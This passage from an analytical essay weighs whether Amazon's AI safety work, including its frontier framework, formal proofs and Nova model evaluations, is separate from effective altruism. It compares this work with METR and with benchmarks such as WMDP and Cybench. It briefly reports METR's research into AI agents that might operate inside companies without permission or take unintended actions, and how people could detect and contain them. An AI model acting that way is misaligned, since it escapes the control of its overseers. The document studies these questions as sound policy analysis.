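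- SecureBio, a biosecurity group that also worked on WMDP, made the Virology Capabilities Test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes supporting it through the AI Safety Fund. The forum is an industry body, and Amazon is a member.

The ties vary in strength. WMDP appeared in March 2024, during the year that Open Philanthropy's last grant was meant to cover, so its lead organisation probably depended heavily on EA-linked money at the time. For the Virology Capabilities Test, an industry body supported people from the same circle of researchers, so an outsider would have trouble assigning the test to either "Amazon's side" or "the EA side".

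Nova 2 Lite would have answered just as many of WMDP's questions correctly if Amazon had paid for the test, but the people who write a test decide what to ask. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) follows an attacker from the idea for a biological weapon through building and testing to release, so Amazon's scores depend on that view of how an attack happens. WMDP also has no separate section on radiological weapons, the one area in which Nemesys found that Nova 2 Lite gave people meaningful help.

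The tests also borrow a good deal from computer security. WMDP's account of a cyberattack draws on work at Lockheed Martin and MITRE, two organisations with long histories in American defence. Cybench's challenges come from ordinary hacking competitions, and its advisers include the cryptographer Dan Boneh. Cybench justifies releasing its code by comparing it with Metasploit, a tool that both security professionals and criminals use. It makes the case, long familiar in computer security, that publishing such tools does more good than harm. So a test with EA-linked funding can still get most of its content from a different field.

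### The case for separateness

If EA had never existed, AWS would almost certainly still have proved parts of s2n correct and sold ARc. It would also have hired researchers on fairness and privacy, since its customers and regulators cared about both. AWS's automated reasoning work and its fairness and privacy research come close to meeting every criterion for a tradition separate from EA.

Even the framework is less dependent on EA than its origins suggest. Amazon promised the White House in July 2023 that it would test models for biological and cyber risks, two months before any company tried a METR-style policy. It then promised governments at Seoul that it would set thresholds. Amazon takes its definition of uplift from the Frontier Model Forum. A company can pick up an idea through such channels without any contact with the people who thought of it, although Amazon did work with METR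 directly.

Amazon also has no threshold for loss of control, the danger that METR cares about most. METR says that it studies advanced AI agents to find out "whether their developers are on track to lose control of them". Amazon was not among the four participants (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) in METR's recent pilot study of whether AI agents could operate inside AI companies without permission. Amazon adopted METR's way of setting rules but mainly applied it to dangers that a security department would recognise, such as misuse by criminals and terrorists.

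Amazon made the framework part of its own company-wide programme for governing responsible AI, and the staff who evaluated Nova Premier gave their affiliation as "Amazon Nova Responsible AI" (Krishna). Amazon describes alignment training as a way to meet its goals on each responsible-AI dimension. METR's worry about alignment is that an AI system broadly more capable than people might pursue goals that conflict with theirs. An engineer could therefore do good alignment work in Amazon's sense for years without thinking about METR's problem.

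### The case against

Much of Amazon's independence from EA comes from work that, like food hygiene, isn't an alternative approach to AI risk. The strands least influenced by EA deal mainly with data breaches, unfair decisions and wrong answers. For the strand that deals directly with catastrophe, Amazon borrowed the basic idea and most of the public tests.

Some of Amazon's work does bear on catastrophic risk. Its security engineers are probably better at protecting a model's weights from theft than most of the people who worry about that risk, and blocking an agent's actions from outside could also help contain a dangerous model. Garman's essay on controlling outcomes could be the start of an engineering account of catastrophic risk, but it does not offer a way to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

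Amazon also shares the idea of containment with METR, which reports that it has recently been studying whether agents might take actions that nobody intended, and whether people could detect and contain those actions. METR researchers and AWS engineers would probably agree on a lot about how to stop an agent that doesn't follow instructions.

Amazon also lacks a standard of evidence that covers all its work. Cook's group wants a proof, the fairness researchers often measure error rates, and under the framework, senior leaders weigh test results. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's security chief, told Observer that companies should have a second AI model check the first one's output on important work, and that many don't. This is reasonable advice, but it relies on the kind of judgement by a language model that ARc's developers compare unfavourably with logic. AWS also treats responsible AI and cloud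 security as different subjects, and its *Responsible AI Lens* calls the dimensions of responsible AI "complementary to engineering considerations such as cloud security".

Amazon's work is therefore better described as three bodies of work than as one tradition. Organisations can share a tradition without agreeing about everything, but their members would normally read each other's work and accept roughly the same kind of evidence. The framework mentions formal proof only briefly, in an appendix about security, and the papers on ARc don't use the framework's thresholds.

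Training is another weak point. People can take a doctorate in formal verification, but Amazon has no comparable route into work on catastrophic risk. It does pay for some outside research through the Amazon Research Awards and centres at the University of Southern California and MIT, and it says these partners work on frontier risks. These programmes could grow, but when Amazon wanted a second opinion on whether Nova could automate AI research, it went to METR.

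The framework may come to depend less on EA-linked groups, because California and the EU have taken up the idea of safety frameworks. If every EA donor stopped giving, Amazon would still have to meet the EU's requirements and perhaps California's. But this would be harder without METR's tests, and regulators might find their own work harder too, since METR has a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on assessing loss of control.

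### Amazon on pace and regulation

Amazon's public positions in 2026 differed from those of the AI developers it invests in. Asianet Newsable reported that September that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had urged the industry to slow down to deal with the risks. Amazon spokesperson Tom Parnell told Bloomberg that companies should release powerful models to the public only after thorough evaluation, and that they do not have to choose between innovation and safety.

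Parnell's position only partly agrees with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, although Asianet Newsable presents it as agreement. It fits Amazon's framework, which restricts the release of dangerous models but not their development. A company can test every model carefully before release and still build the next one as fast as possible. Slowing the whole industry would restrict development too, and nothing in his reported remarks supports a slowdown.

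Schmidt was more explicit in November, when he told Observer that it was "super super important" for the industry and for Western allies "to not overly constrain model production". The word "overly" leaves room for some rules. According to Asianet Newsable, Amazon also wants companies to work with governments on mandatory protections. That would go well beyond a voluntary framework, but the report paraphrases an email, so the word "mandatory" may not be reliable. No report has turned up of Amazon signing the September 2026 White House accord on AI safety.

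These statements could reflect an engineering culture that trusts checks more than delays, but they fit Amazon's commercial interests just as well. If Anthropic and OpenAI trained fewer models, they would need less of the computing that Amazon sells them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company also sells computing equipment, dismissed proposals for a slowdown and stricter oversight, while Amazon took a milder position. A better test of Amazon's principles would be a case in which caution cost it a lot of money, such as withholding a finished flagship model, but no such case is publicly known.

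Agreeing to slow down AI development would not have made Amazon part of effective altruism either. Views on pace are weak evidence of which tradition someone belongs to. People can want a slower pace because they fear for their jobs or distrust large companies, and an effective altruist might oppose a slowdown because it would delay new medicines.

### Plainer descriptions

Four more ordinary descriptions could explain much of what Amazon does, without any appeal to a new tradition.

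"Security engineering" best describes Amazon's work on agents and infrastructure. Madelein van der Hout, the Forrester analyst, came close to this view when she told Observer that Amazon is applying familiar security practices to agents, such as restricting what they can access and recording what they do. The description also explains why Amazon's framework covers stolen weights at such length. It is a weaker explanation for the fairness research and for the threshold for automated AI research, where the danger may come from using a model as intended.

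Comparing Amazon's framework to safety-critical engineering, the discipline behind aircraft and nuclear power stations, would be more flattering. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI drew their criteria from such industries, and Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to meet similar standards, but neither group claims that Amazon already does. Amazon's no-blame rule and the proofs about s2n would fit that discipline, but the framework as a whole would not. An aircraft maker has to set an acceptable failure rate and satisfy an independent regulator before anyone flies. Amazon's framework does not define an acceptable level of risk, and it lets the company approve its own launches.

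Nobody seems to have argued at length that Amazon's safety work is product quality control, perhaps because this is too obvious for some products. A bank buys ARc for the same reason it buys accurate accounting software. But quality control doesn't explain why Amazon tests models for knowledge of virology, since few banks would ask for those tests.

Compliance helps explain those tests, since Amazon wrote the framework to keep a promise to governments. No one appears to have made this argument about Amazon in particular either. Compliance also accounts well for the framework's timing and for how closely the dangers it covers match those in other companies' policies. But it doesn't explain why Amazon strengthened its filters after the radiological finding, when Nova 2 Lite was still below the threshold.
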